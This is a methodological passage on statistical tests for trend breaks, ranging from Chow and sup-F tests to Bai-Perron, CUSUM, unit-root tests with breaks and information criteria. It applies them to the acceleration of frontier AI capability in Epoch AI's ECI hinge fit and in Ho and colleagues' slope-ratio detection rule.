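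The p-value can depend heavily on the distribution used. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model of US GDP on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and found a largest Wald statistic of 27. An ordinary chi-square table, which does not account for the search over break dates, gives a p-value below 0.001. Andrews's distribution gives 0.008, and the bootstrap gives 0.106, which is not significant even at the 10% level. The bootstrap requires errors that are not correlated over time, but it allows for a time trend, according to the paper that set out the theory, *Testing for structural change in conditional models* (1998).

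The US National Cancer Institute faces the same problem with cancer rates, and its Joinpoint software fits joined lines to them. According to its training slides, the traditional F test can't be used after a search for the joins. One option in the software is a permutation test, which shuffles the residuals from the simpler model, adds them back to the fitted line and searches again. The institute explains that the test rejects the simpler model if the evidence for an extra join is as strong in only a few of the shuffled series as in the real one. Shuffling also assumes that the order of the residuals carries no information.

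### Why a trend needs its own thresholds

Andrews's thresholds apply to explanatory variables that behave alike throughout the sample, such as a constant or a growth rate that varies around a fixed average. Such a variable has provided half of its information by the middle of the sample. A time trend has provided much less by then, because the sum of t², with t counted up from zero, has reached only an eighth of its final value. Kurozumi shows that this changes how the statistics at different dates are correlated, and therefore the distribution of the largest one. With 15% trimming, Kurozumi's threshold for a change in both the level and slope of a trend is 12.80, compared with 11.72 in Andrews's table. On the F scale, 12.80 becomes 6.40, more than double the long-sample value of 3.00 for a known date.

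The right threshold also depends on which part of the trend line changes. *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (Doornik, 2022) replaced the tables of thresholds with a formula fitted to simulations. The table here shows the formula's 5% thresholds for a long series with 15% trimming.

| Change under test | Known date | Searched date |
|---|---|---|
| Level, in a series without a trend | 3.84 | 9.4 |
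| Level, around a trend | 3.84 | 10.8 |
| Slope, with the lines joined (hinge) | 3.84 | 5.9 |
| Level and slope together | 5.99 | 13.5 |

Doornik's statistic also tests the changes from one period to the next and uses the larger result, so its thresholds are slightly higher than those of a plain sup-F test.

A hinge needs a much lower threshold because moving the join slightly barely changes the fitted line, so noise has fewer separate chances of producing an apparent break. A level shift around a trend needs the highest threshold because the slope absorbs part of any jump, and the patterns that remain differ more from date to date.

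Doornik simulated series of 1,000 observations without a break and applied standard 5% thresholds designed for series without a trend. Tests for a level shift around a trend gave false alarms 12.7% of the time, and tests for a change in level and slope did so 8.6% of the time. For a hinge the rate was only 1.5%, so the test would also miss real slope changes that a correct threshold would catch.

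### Several breaks

Bai and Perron's method, published in 1998 and extended in 2003, searches for several breaks at once. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest sum of squared residuals. Trying every combination of dates is impractical in a long series, but a series of n points contains at most n(n+1)/2 possible segments, so their algorithm fits each segment once and then finds the best way to join segments end to end.

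The number of breaks is usually unknown too. Casini and Perron suggest starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, typically five. If the result is significant, the analyst can test one break against two, then two against three, and stop when the next break is not significant. Starting with a test for one break can fail if growth speeds up for a few years and then returns to its old path, because a single break improves the fit very little and the analyst may stop before reaching the two-break model that fits well.

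A test for two breaks is not always better when a series has two breaks. In Kurozumi's simulations, the single-break test had more power when both breaks went in the same direction, because one bend captured most of the curve. The two-break test did better when the second break reversed the first and the series had 120 points. Testing for each extra break also raises the threshold for a significant result. With 15% trimming, the threshold for a trend is 12.80 for one break, 21.05 for two and 27.02 for three.

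An analyst can find shifts in a series' mean one at a time, because a one-break fit to a series with two breaks settles on one of the true dates if the sample is long enough. Casini and Perron report that this fails for breaks in a linear trend, where the one-break fit can settle on a date when no break occurred. Doornik's simulations show the same failure and support Yang's (2017) remedy of looking for break dates in the period-to-period changes, where a change in slope appears as a shift in the mean.

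Bai and Perron's algorithm also treats each segment separately, so it cannot keep the lines joined. With a break after the third of six points, joined lines require an extra variable that runs 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The algorithm in effect uses 0, 0, 0, 4, 5, 6, which adds a jump. Doornik's alternative removes one break at a time and checks whether another date would fit better. It handles joined lines but does not guarantee the best set of dates.

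The method also needs a minimum segment length, which is a problem for short AI series. With 15 points, 15% trimming allows segments of two points. A line can fit any two points exactly, so the algorithm can remove two large adjacent residuals by giving those points their own segment. A minimum of three points still allows four breaks, giving a model with ten coefficients and four break dates fitted to only 15 scores.

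Doornik's simulations use only settings that leave at least five points per segment. With 15 scores, this minimum allows six possible dates for a single break. Two breaks must come after the fifth and tenth points, and three are impossible. Requiring five points per segment also delays detection. At the average rate in Epoch AI's ECI trend, 17 frontier models in four years, the five models needed after a break take about 14 months to arrive.

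Finding a break is easier than dating it. Hansen's best estimate for the GDP break was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave one from 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate. Casini and Perron explain that intervals from the first method tend to be too narrow for small breaks, while those from the second can cover almost the whole sample.

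### Breaks near the end of the series

Forecasters care most about recent breaks, which trimming excludes. The CUSUM test needs no candidate dates. The analyst fits a line to the first few points, forecasts the next score, adds the actual score to the sample, refits and repeats. The analyst also divides each forecast error by its expected size and keeps a running total. If the trend is stable, positive and negative errors roughly cancel. After a speed-up, the forecasts are repeatedly too low and the total drifts upwards. If the break is large enough, the total crosses a boundary.

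In the ten-point example, all seven forecasts from year 3 onwards are too low, by between 1 and 4.4 points, but the running total ends at 4.6, well below the 5% boundary of 8.0. This is partly because the test estimates the noise from a single line fitted to the whole series. The break raises that estimate to a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with about 1.4 around two lines, which makes the run of errors look less unusual. Casini and Perron warn that tests that do not model the break explicitly, including CUSUM, can become less likely to detect a break as it gets larger. A companion test, CUSUMSQ, adds up squared errors and is better suited to detecting changes in variance.

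Checking for a break every time a new model comes out is another version of the search problem. Ten independent tests at the 5% level give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive tests on a growing series are not independent, but the chance of a false alarm still grows as tests are added. Chu, Stinchcombe and White, in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996), dealt with this by fitting the model to a stable initial period and drawing a boundary that widens over time, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at 5%. One such boundary for a running total starts at 2.8 standard deviations, against 1.96 for a single test, and reaches 2.9 when the sample has doubled. The 5% limit holds only if the initial period was stable, and a break that comes long after that period can take a long time to detect.

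When the suspected break is already known to be recent, Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, offers a more direct test that works with as few as one later observation. A Chow test can also handle so few points, but only with independent, normal errors, however long the earlier series is. Andrews instead uses the earlier data to find out how large an ordinary run of errors can be. In Hansen's account, the analyst

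1. fits the model to the whole series and takes the residuals of the last m points
2. combines them into one number that measures how far they depart from the model
3. slides a window of m points through the earlier data and calculates the same number for each position, leaving about half of the window out of the fit each time
4. takes as the p-value the share of earlier windows with a number at least as large.

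Hansen applied this test to the last three years of the GDP data, at forecast horizons of one to eight quarters. The three-quarter horizon gave a p-value of 0.02, but a version of the test that allows for correlated errors gave 0.29. None of the other 14 p-values was below 0.05, and Hansen concluded that the evidence did not suggest a recent break.

Using the test with a trend requires some care because time takes larger values in the final window than in any earlier one. Andrews and Kim (2003), in *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests*, developed a related test that allows variables such as a time trend. Both tests are limited when the series is short. With 15 scores, the last two of them suspect, there are only 12 earlier two-score windows, so even without a break the final pair would be the most extreme about one time in 13. A test at a true 5% level would need at least 19 earlier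 windows.

Collecting more early data only partly helps in detecting a recent change in trend, because it shows the size of normal errors but adds no information about the few later points. For this reason, McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, describes such tests as inconsistent, meaning that their power need not approach 100% as the series grows. McCracken adds that in simulations they can still have reasonable power.

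### How much a break date should cost

Another way to choose between one line and two is an information criterion, which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of fit. The two best-known ones are

AIC = n × ln(S/n) + 2p

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + p × ln n

where S is the sum of squared residuals and p is the number of estimated quantities. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. BIC is stricter than AIC once there are eight or more points.

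Fitting separate lines adds two coefficients, but the break date is also estimated, and the criteria do not specify how to count it. Hall, Osborn and Sakkas (2013), in *Inference on structural breaks using information criteria*, proposed a penalty that treats each break as equivalent to three regression coefficients. In their simulations, BIC with this penalty performed well overall against sequential testing, as did the Hannan–Quinn criterion, a similar measure with a milder penalty. Their follow-up, *Structural break inference using information criteria* (2015), covers a different estimation method. It again favours a larger penalty for a break date than for a coefficient, and finds that AIC badly overestimates the number of breaks.

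In the ten-point example, the result depends on the penalty. The best pair of separate lines, with the break after year 3, reduces n × ln(S/n) by 10.7 compared with a single line. These lines cross at year 3.6, so a hinge there gives the same fit with one fewer coefficient. Either model beats the single line if its added penalty is below 10.7.

| Charge for the date, in coefficients | Separate lines, AIC | Separate lines, BIC | Hinge, AIC | Hinge, BIC |
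|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 9.2 |

With the full penalty for estimating the break date, BIC supports a break if the two lines must meet at that date but not if they can be separate, although both models fit the data equally well. An analyst who reports that "BIC prefers a break" should therefore state the penalty for the date and whether the lines had to meet.

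The rule of counting a break date as three coefficients may not apply to joined lines. Hall and colleagues studied standard regressions, in which moving the break past a data point switches that point to the other line and changes the fit abruptly. When the lines are joined, a small move changes the fit only slightly. If the slope change is clear, the date then behaves much like an ordinary coefficient, which suggests counting it as closer to one. If the slope change is small, the data hardly determine the date and this argument fails. *Partial Structural Break Identification* (Han and Taamouti, 2016) extends the approach to breaks in only some of the coefficients, but requiring the lines to meet is a different restriction.

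Joined-line models have no single standard penalty. The Joinpoint software offers both BIC and BIC3, which has a harsher penalty. The National Cancer Institute describes a rule that uses BIC when slope changes are small relative to the noise and BIC3 otherwise. The software's current default is a weighted version of BIC, which replaced the permutation test. The National Cancer Institute says that BIC3 gives similar results to that test with much less computation. For a short AI series, a sensible check is whether penalties of one and three select the same model.

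### What each test can detect

| Test | Contamination it detects | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow | A change in level, slope or both at one date | A date fixed in advance; independent, normal errors with constant variance | Breaks far from the chosen date |
| Sup-F | One change in level, slope or both at an unknown date | Thresholds that match the type of trend and break; a fairly long series or simulated thresholds | Breaks in the trimmed ends; some pairs of breaks that cancel |
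| Andrews–Ploberger averages | The same as sup-F, including breaks with a blurred date | The same as sup-F | The same as sup-F; the average itself gives no date |
| Bai–Perron | Several changes in level or slope | A minimum segment length; separate lines, unless the algorithm is adapted for hinges | Short-lived regimes and recent breaks; almost everything beyond one break with 15 points |
| CUSUM | A lasting drift in forecast errors after a level or slope change | A stable early sample and independent errors | Late breaks, and some large ones that inflate the noise estimate |
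| Real-time monitoring | A new level or slope change as data arrive | A stable initial period | Breaks within that period; slow to detect breaks long after it |
| End-of-sample | A recent change in level or slope, even with one later point | Earlier errors that are a fair guide to later ones; a version suited to trends | Earlier breaks; small recent ones; whether the change will last |
| AIC or BIC | One or several changes in level or slope | A suitable charge for each date | Small breaks if the charge is high; with a low charge, it finds breaks that aren't there |

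## Tests when shocks may be permanent, and when data are few

The tests in the previous section compare a possible break with the ordinary scatter of points around a trend. In a unit-root series, shocks accumulate, so that scatter has no fixed size. An analyst therefore needs to know whether shocks are permanent before testing for a break. But the usual way to find out is to check whether the series returns to its trend, which requires knowing whether the trend has a break. Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, call this a circular testing problem.

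An overlooked break makes fading shocks look permanent. A unit-root test estimates ρ, the share of last period's deviation that survives, and checks whether the estimate is far enough below 1. If the fitted trend leaves out a break, the residuals stay on one side of the line for long stretches, which raises the estimate. With many evenly spaced points and independent noise of variance σ², the estimate settles near

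V / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the pattern that the break leaves in the residuals. For a slope change of g halfway through a sample of length T, V is g²T²/192. If g is 7.2 ECI points a year, T is four years and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, then V is 4.3 and the estimate of ρ is 0.81, although none of the noise carries over. A longer sample increases V and pushes the estimate closer to 1. A level shift does less damage. Halfway through the sample, a shift of size d gives a V of d²/16 whatever the length, so a jump of 4 points in the same noise would give an estimate of 0.5.

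The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because lasting shocks cause ordinary tests to find breaks that aren't there. Even fading shocks do this to some extent. In a long series, the true variance of an estimated slope change is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the value from the usual formula. At ρ = 0.5 this ratio is 3, and a 5% test for a slope change at a known date gives a false alarm 26% of the time. At ρ = 0.8 the ratio is 9 and the false-alarm rate is 51%. At ρ = 1 no fixed threshold works, because the F statistic grows in proportion to the number of observations. Casini and Perron warn that sup-type tests can have the wrong false-alarm rate when errors are strongly correlated over time, and suggest a bootstrap as a possible remedy.

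### Perron's three models

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, got round the circularity by assuming that the date of the break was known. The test allows for a break whether or not the series has a unit root, so the two hypotheses differ only in whether ordinary shocks fade. If they fade, the series is

y_t = a + b × t + d × D_t + g × H_t + u_t

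where D_t is 0 up to the break and 1 afterwards, and H_t counts the periods since the break (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on). If they last, it is

y_t = y_(t−1) + b + d × P_t + g × D_t + ε_t

where P_t is 1 in the first period after the break and 0 otherwise. In this second version, a level shift is just one unusually large shock, and a slope change is a lasting change in the drift.

To choose between the two, the analyst fits a regression that covers both,

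y_t = ρ × y_(t−1) + α + β × t + break terms + recent changes in y + e_t

and tests whether ρ is below 1. The recent changes absorb short-run correlation. The break terms depend on the model.

| Model | Type of break | Break terms in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| A, "crash" | Level shift | D_t and P_t |
| B, "changing growth" | Slope change | D_t and H_t |
| C | Both | D_t, H_t and P_t |

The test needs the term P_t even though it affects only one observation. Without it, a large level shift in a unit-root series would distort the test, and the distortion would grow with the size of the shift.

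Perron applied the test to 14 annual US series on output, prices, wages and similar quantities, which Nelson and Plosser had assembled. The series ended in 1970, and some went back to 1860. In 1982 Nelson and Plosser had reported that nearly all of them seemed to have a unit root, which suggested that most shocks to the economy were permanent. Perron allowed a one-time drop in level after the crash of 1929 and, in a separate series of postwar quarterly real GNP, a slower slope after the oil price shock of 1973. With these breaks, Perron rejected the unit root for most of the series and concluded that the only persistent shocks were those of 1929 and 1973. Perron also showed that if fluctuations are stationary around a breaking trend, a standard test can't reject the unit root even in an infinitely long sample.

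### When the data choose the date

Perron knew about 1929 and 1973 before running the test, so treating those dates as given raises the same problem as a Chow test at a date picked from a chart. Zivot and Andrews (1992) therefore ran the test at every permitted date and kept the date with the most negative t-ratio for ρ = 1, which most favours trend stationarity. They used stricter thresholds to account for this search.

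This weakened Perron's results but did not overturn all of them. FORRT's *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, an entry on Perron's paper in a catalogue of replications, quotes Zivot and Andrews as finding less evidence against the unit root than Perron did for many of the series, but stronger evidence against it for several, including industrial production, nominal GNP and real GNP. Lumsdaine and Papell (1997) then searched for two breaks instead of one and found more evidence against the unit root than Zivot and Andrews, but less than Perron.

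Both of these later tests have a flaw that Perron's lacked. They calculate their thresholds for a unit-root series with no break, so a rejection can mean that the series is trend-stationary, or that it has a unit root and a break. Lee and Strazicich (2003), in *Minimum Lagrange multiplier unit root test with two structural breaks*, designed a test that allows breaks under both hypotheses. The analyst

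1. takes the changes from one period to the next and estimates normal growth and the breaks from those
2. subtracts the resulting trend from the original series
3. checks whether a high detrended level tends to precede a fall, as it should if shocks fade
4. repeats this for every pair of break dates and keeps the most negative result.

When the trend is estimated from changes, a level shift affects only one of them, so in a long series its size and date barely affect the statistic's distribution or the thresholds. If the slope can change too, the 5% threshold varies slightly with the break dates, from −5.59 to −5.74 in the cases that Lee and Strazicich tabulate. Searching for the break dates changes the threshold more. For two level shifts in 100 observations, it is −3.05 if the dates are known and −3.84 if they are not.

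Lee and Strazicich compared their test with Lumsdaine and Papell's on simulated series of 100 observations. Some series had a unit root. In the others, 90% of each deviation survived to the next period, so shocks faded slowly. The table shows how often each test rejected the unit root. Any level shifts came a quarter and half of the way through the series, and their sizes are in standard deviations of a single period's shock.

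| Shifts in the series | Unit root: Lumsdaine–Papell | Unit root: Lee–Strazicich | Fading shocks: Lumsdaine–Papell | Fading shocks: Lee–Strazicich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 5.8% | 9.8% | 28.2% |
| Two of size 5 | 19.2% | 6.9% | 31.8% | 20.0% |
| Two of size 10 | 74.8% | 3.7% | 95.4% | 4.9% |

When shifts are large, the older test rejects a true unit root three times in four, so its 95% success rate when shocks fade is weak evidence of its reliability. It also tends to place the break one period too early. The newer test rejects a true unit root only about 5% of the time, but it misses most of the series in which shocks do fade, and with two large shifts it does no better than chance. A rejection from the newer test is therefore good evidence that shocks fade, but a failure to reject is almost no evidence either way.

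On the 14 Nelson–Plosser series, Lumsdaine and Papell's test rejected the unit root for six at the 5% level, and the new test rejected it for four. Both tests rejected it for only two series, industrial production and the unemployment rate. After twenty years of work on the same data, whether a test rejected the unit root still depended on how it treated breaks.

International data show the same sensitivity. Kejriwal and Lopez list earlier studies of output that allowed for breaks, one of which rejected a unit root in one of seven countries and another in 14 of 18. Unlike those studies, they first tested for breaks, using methods that work whether or not shocks are permanent, and then tested for a unit root, allowing for breaks under both hypotheses. They found strong evidence in favour of a unit root in GDP per person in 19 rich countries from 1870 to 2006.

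They allowed at most two breaks in each series of 137 observations, partly because a unit-root process is the limiting case of a stationary process with a break every period. An analyst who allows enough breaks can therefore describe any random walk as stationary around a changing trend.

### Trend-break tests that work in either case

Kejriwal and Lopez could reverse the order because econometricians had developed break tests whose thresholds hold for both kinds of series. These tests differ in what they estimate first.

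In *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, Vogelsang (1997) regresses a series on a trend, break terms and its own past values, which absorb the correlation between periods. The analyst calculates a Wald statistic for each possible break date and takes the maximum or one of the Andrews–Ploberger averages. The result has a known distribution whether shocks fade or are permanent, but the two distributions differ. When shocks fade slowly and the analyst can't tell which distribution applies, Vogelsang proposes conservative thresholds designed for series with nearly permanent shocks. These reduce false alarms but miss some real breaks. Vogelsang applied the tests to macroeconomic series and rejected a stable trend in many of them.

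Vogelsang also found that a test based on the plain mean of the Wald statistics can become less likely to detect a break as the break grows, and that tests based on the exponential average or the maximum have more power. In Kurozumi's simulations, however, the plain mean did best, so the ranking depends on the setting.

In 2001 Vogelsang proposed a second approach, which multiplies the break statistic by a factor based on a unit-root test. When shocks seem permanent, the factor shrinks the statistic just enough that the same threshold is valid whether or not they are. According to Casini and Perron, the resulting break test has little power when the series has a unit root.

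Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009), in *Simple, Robust, and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis*, test for a change in slope using a weighted average of two t-ratios. They get one from a regression on the scores themselves, which suits fading shocks, and the other from the changes in the scores, which suits permanent shocks. They calculate the weights from the data, and in a long series nearly all the weight goes to the appropriate t-ratio. When the break date is unknown, they take the largest value of each statistic over the permitted dates before averaging. They then rescale one of them so that the same threshold applies to both kinds of shock at the chosen significance level.

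In the ten-point series from the previous section, the evidence for a break depends on whether shocks fade or last. If they fade, a hinge fit with the join at year 4 shows a clear break, with an F of 12.9, which is a t-ratio of 3.6. If they last, the test compares the average yearly changes before and after the join. The changes are 4, −2, 4 and 2 before it and 3, 5, 2, 6 and 2 after it, so the averages are 2 and 3.6. The t-ratio for the difference is only 1.0, which noise alone would match or exceed about one time in three, so this test gives no evidence of a break.

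The residuals in this series suggest that shocks fade. The estimate of ρ is −0.72 for residuals around the hinge, because high and low scores tend to alternate. It is 0.26 for residuals around a single straight line, so leaving out the break makes shocks look more persistent here too.

In *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component* (2007; final version 2009), Perron and Yabu first estimate ρ and correct the estimate for its known downward bias. If the corrected estimate is within 1/√n of 1, where n is the number of observations, they set it to exactly 1. They then transform each variable in the regression, including the trend and break terms, by subtracting ρ times its previous value, and test for the break in the transformed data. The transformation is the same as taking changes when ρ is 1, and it removes only the correlation that is present when ρ is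 smaller.

The estimate is rounded up to 1 because, if it were only close to 1, the statistic would have a different distribution than in the stationary case. With the rounding and the exponential average of the Wald statistics, the thresholds for an unknown break date are almost identical whether the series is stationary or its shocks are permanent. Casini and Perron judge this test the most powerful of the group overall.

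### Fewer than 20 uneven points

All of these tests depend on estimating how long shocks last, and a frontier series contains very little information about that. Suppose a series has 17 evenly spaced points, the number in Epoch AI's ECI trend. If the series is a pure random walk, the estimate of ρ after detrending averages roughly 0.5 instead of 1, because the fitted line absorbs some of the random movement. If the true ρ is 0.5, the estimate averages roughly 0.25. The sampling error of each estimate is a little over 0.2, so the estimates from the two cases overlap heavily.

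This undermines the first step of Perron and Yabu's method. With 17 points, their rule rounds ρ up to 1 when the estimate exceeds 0.76. Before the bias correction, the estimate for a true random walk would usually be lower than that. The correction fixes the average of the estimates but not their spread. A bootstrap has the same weakness. If the analyst simulates series with a ρ of 0.5 when the true value is 1, the threshold will be far too lenient.

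Uneven release dates are another problem, because these tests use a single ρ for the share of a shock that remains from each observation to the next. If half of a shock remains after a year, ρ would have to be 0.97 for models released two weeks apart, but about 0.5 for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were released almost a year apart.

Using the frontier series also removes evidence that the tests need. After an unusually good model, a trend-stationary series would fall back towards its trend line, but the frontier is a running maximum and can't fall. Measurement error, by contrast, makes a random walk look as if its shocks fade, because an error in one model's score does not carry over to the next.

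None of these tests can settle whether a frontier AI series has a unit root, and the robust break tests can't be relied on to adapt to whichever case is true. Even with 100 evenly spaced observations and no breaks, Lee and Strazicich's test had only a 28% chance of detecting that shocks fade slowly. Working out the result both for permanent shocks and for fading ones is more informative, because it shows whether the conclusion depends on that assumption.

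The permanent-shock case is easy to calculate even with uneven dates. Ignoring measurement error, the best estimate of growth over any period simply joins its first and last points, and its variance is the variance of a year's shocks divided by the length of the period in years. Epoch AI's two-line fit to ECI has slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year over about 2.3 and 1.7 years. If s is the standard deviation of a year's permanent shocks, the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is

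s × √(1/2.3 + 1/1.7) ≈ 1.01 × s

The difference of 7.2 exceeds two standard errors only if s is below about 3.6 points, or roughly five months of progress at the earlier pace. Searching for the break date would lower that limit. Whether shocks to frontier capability are that small is a judgement about how AI progress works, and 17 data points provide little evidence on it.

### False alarms in simulated AI data

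Ho and colleagues tried a simple rule for detecting an acceleration. They fit two line segments to frontier scores, estimating the breakpoint as part of the fit, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio exceeded a set value.

They tested the rule on synthetic data, where they knew the true trend. In their typical setup, 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027, then accelerates by a chosen factor. The initial pace is based on the real trend, about 0.55 units a year on their paper's original scale. Thirty benchmarks get harder at that initial pace throughout. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and they keep only scores between 5% and 95%. They then estimate capabilities from these scores as they do with real data, and apply the rule to the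 estimates.

With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when every model accelerated. The researchers varied three features of the data:

- Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.
- Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only some did.
- The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

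The effect of noise roughly matches the least-squares formula. If models arrive at a steady rate, the standard error of a slope fitted to the last t months is proportional to the noise divided by t^1.5. With eight times the noise, reaching the same precision therefore takes 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long.

Detection would probably be slower with real data. The simulation has 60 new models a year, while Epoch AI's study of ECI covered 149 in four years, or about 37 a year. The simulated noise is also independent and normally distributed, whereas three of four tests rejected normality for the real residuals. Extreme values would matter more than usual here because a frontier series selects them.

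A detector needs to avoid false alarms as well as detect changes quickly. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the rule still reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Permanent shocks would have made false alarms more frequent, but the synthetic series had none.

The rate varies so much because a slope ratio measures the size of an apparent change but not its uncertainty. Suppose growth is steady at 0.55 units a year and an analyst fits a line to five evenly spaced models from the latest three months. The chance that the fitted slope reaches 1.1, twice the true slope, is 1.5% if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, 14% if it is 0.1, and 29% if it is 0.2. Choosing the most striking breakpoint from several would increase all three percentages.

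A significance test fixes the false-alarm rate, usually at 5%, and requires a larger slope ratio when the data are noisy or the window is short. The slope-ratio rule instead fixes the required ratio, so its false-alarm rate changes with the data. The rule can also miss changes that the data clearly support. Ho and colleagues applied a cut-off of 2 to real scores, where the ratio fell just short. With that cut-off, a true 1.8-fold acceleration would become less likely to trigger the rule as more data came in.

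With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm is limited evidence of a real acceleration. Even if the rule caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. This would raise a 10% probability to 23%. With the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations, 14%, the probability would rise to 44%, and with the highest it would rise to 17%.

Ho and colleagues describe the rule as useful for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation. They call it fairly ad hoc and suggest replacing it with methods from time-series analysis or sequential testing. A modest improvement would be to keep the slope ratio but simulate many series without a break, using the actual release dates and measurement errors, and set the cut-off at the ratio that only 5% of them exceed. Running the simulations once with fading shocks and once with permanent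 ones would show how much the cut-off depends on which kind is assumed, since the assumption can't be tested with the available data. In either case, the stricter cut-off would take longer to reach than the two to three months in the original simulations.

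## Breaks found in measures of AI capability

Using real scores, Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the cut-off of 2 that their rule uses to identify an acceleration. Other analysts have since looked for this break in other data, and most also place it in 2024. A benchmark of research skill has a sharper break, in December 2025.

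### The hinge in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI repeated the analysis on ECI, which normally leaves out models from before 2023. To lengthen the series, Epoch AI included older models with as few as three benchmark scores. The 17 frontier points run from Gopher in December 2021 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

Epoch AI fitted a hinge at each of 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. It estimated intervals by resampling the models with replacement, rebuilding the frontier and repeating the fit.

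| Quantity | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Later slope divided by earlier slope | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The interval for the date of the break is 17 months long and starts three days after the release of GPT-4. The speed-up could be anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3. The study does not independently confirm what Ho and colleagues found, because the two studies both use the hinge method and share most of their frontier models and many benchmarks.

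### Allowing for the search

Epoch AI compared the hinge with a single line using AIC and BIC, and counted the break date as one parameter.

| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Hinge | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

These figures are enough to recover an F test. Taking the AIC penalties of 4 and 8 off again leaves n × ln(S/n), which is 44.8 for the line and 35.6 for the hinge. With 17 points, the ratio of the two sums of squared residuals is

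exp(9.2 / 17) = 1.72

The hinge adds one slope and leaves 14 degrees of freedom, so

F = (1.72 − 1) × 14 ≈ 10

Fitting both models directly to the 17 published scores gives the same F statistic. The squared residuals sum to 237 for the line and 138 for the hinge.

Epoch AI searched for the break date, so the threshold for F is higher than it would be for a date fixed in advance. With a fixed date, the 5% threshold is 4.6, and an F of 10 would have a p-value of 0.007. Doornik's threshold for a searched hinge is 5.9, but that applies to a long, evenly spaced series with 15% trimming, and the threshold for seventeen clustered points is higher. If the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, a geometric bound gives the maximum probability that a search over these dates would reach a given F by chance. The bound depends on how much the shape of the hinge changes as the join moves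 through the sample.

| Rule for accepting a break | F required | False alarms after a search, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test at a known date | 4.6 | 23% |
| BIC, date counted as one parameter | 5.5 | 17% |
| 5% test for a searched hinge, long series | 5.9 | 15% |
| 5% test for a searched hinge, these 17 dates | 9.4 | 5% |
| BIC, date counted as three parameters | 13.3 | 2% |

An F of 10 narrowly passes the appropriate 5% test. After allowing for the search for the break date, the p-value is at most about 0.04, roughly six times the p-value for a date known in advance.

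The last row shows why BIC can favor the single line instead. If the break date counts as three parameters, the hinge's BIC rises to 52.7, above the single line's 50.4. BIC favors the single line whenever the date counts as more than about 2.2 parameters. Hall and colleagues' count of three is for unjoined lines, and how much lower it should be for a hinge is debatable when the interval for the date covers more than a third of the sample.

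Epoch AI also resampled the frontier points 2,000 times. The hinge had a better AIC than the line in 90% of the samples and a better BIC in about 80%, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two AI models. The resampling can't show how often a hinge would fit better if growth had been steady, because every sample comes from data that already contain the apparent bend.

These results all assume independent residuals. If shocks to capability are permanent, the break is significant only when the shocks are small, as the previous section showed.

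### A lull, a bend or a curve

The errors are also larger for the early models. The first five frontier models, from Gopher to GPT-4, account for 78% of the squared residuals around the hinge. GPT-3.5 is 6.5 points above the fitted line and Gopher is 5.9 below it, while every later model is within 2.6 points. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023, some of which have very wide intervals, such as Gopher's, which runs from 82 to 110.

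Epoch AI reports that leaving out the pre-2023 data does not substantially change its conclusions. The published scores support this for the existence of a break but not for the size of the speed-up. Without the four models from 2021 and 2022, and with the break kept at 8 April 2024, the slope is 2.7 points a year before the break and 16.2 after it. The evidence for a break gets stronger, and the speed-up grows from 1.85-fold to sixfold.

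That happens because only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus remain before the break, and their scores differ by less than a point. GPT-4 was unusually good for its date, about 4 points above a single line through the whole series, and no model beat it for almost a year. A series that starts with GPT-4 therefore starts with a lull. The lull also affects the full series, where the three frontier models released between February and mid-May 2024 are each about 6 points below the single line. The hinge may partly reflect a leap in early 2023, a pause, and then a return to the earlier path.

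Growth could also have picked up gradually. A break test checks whether two straight lines fit the data better than one, and two lines will also fit better when the trend is a smooth upward curve. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that if the true trend is a polynomial of degree above one, the test will almost certainly reject the no-break model in a long enough sample, even though no break exists.

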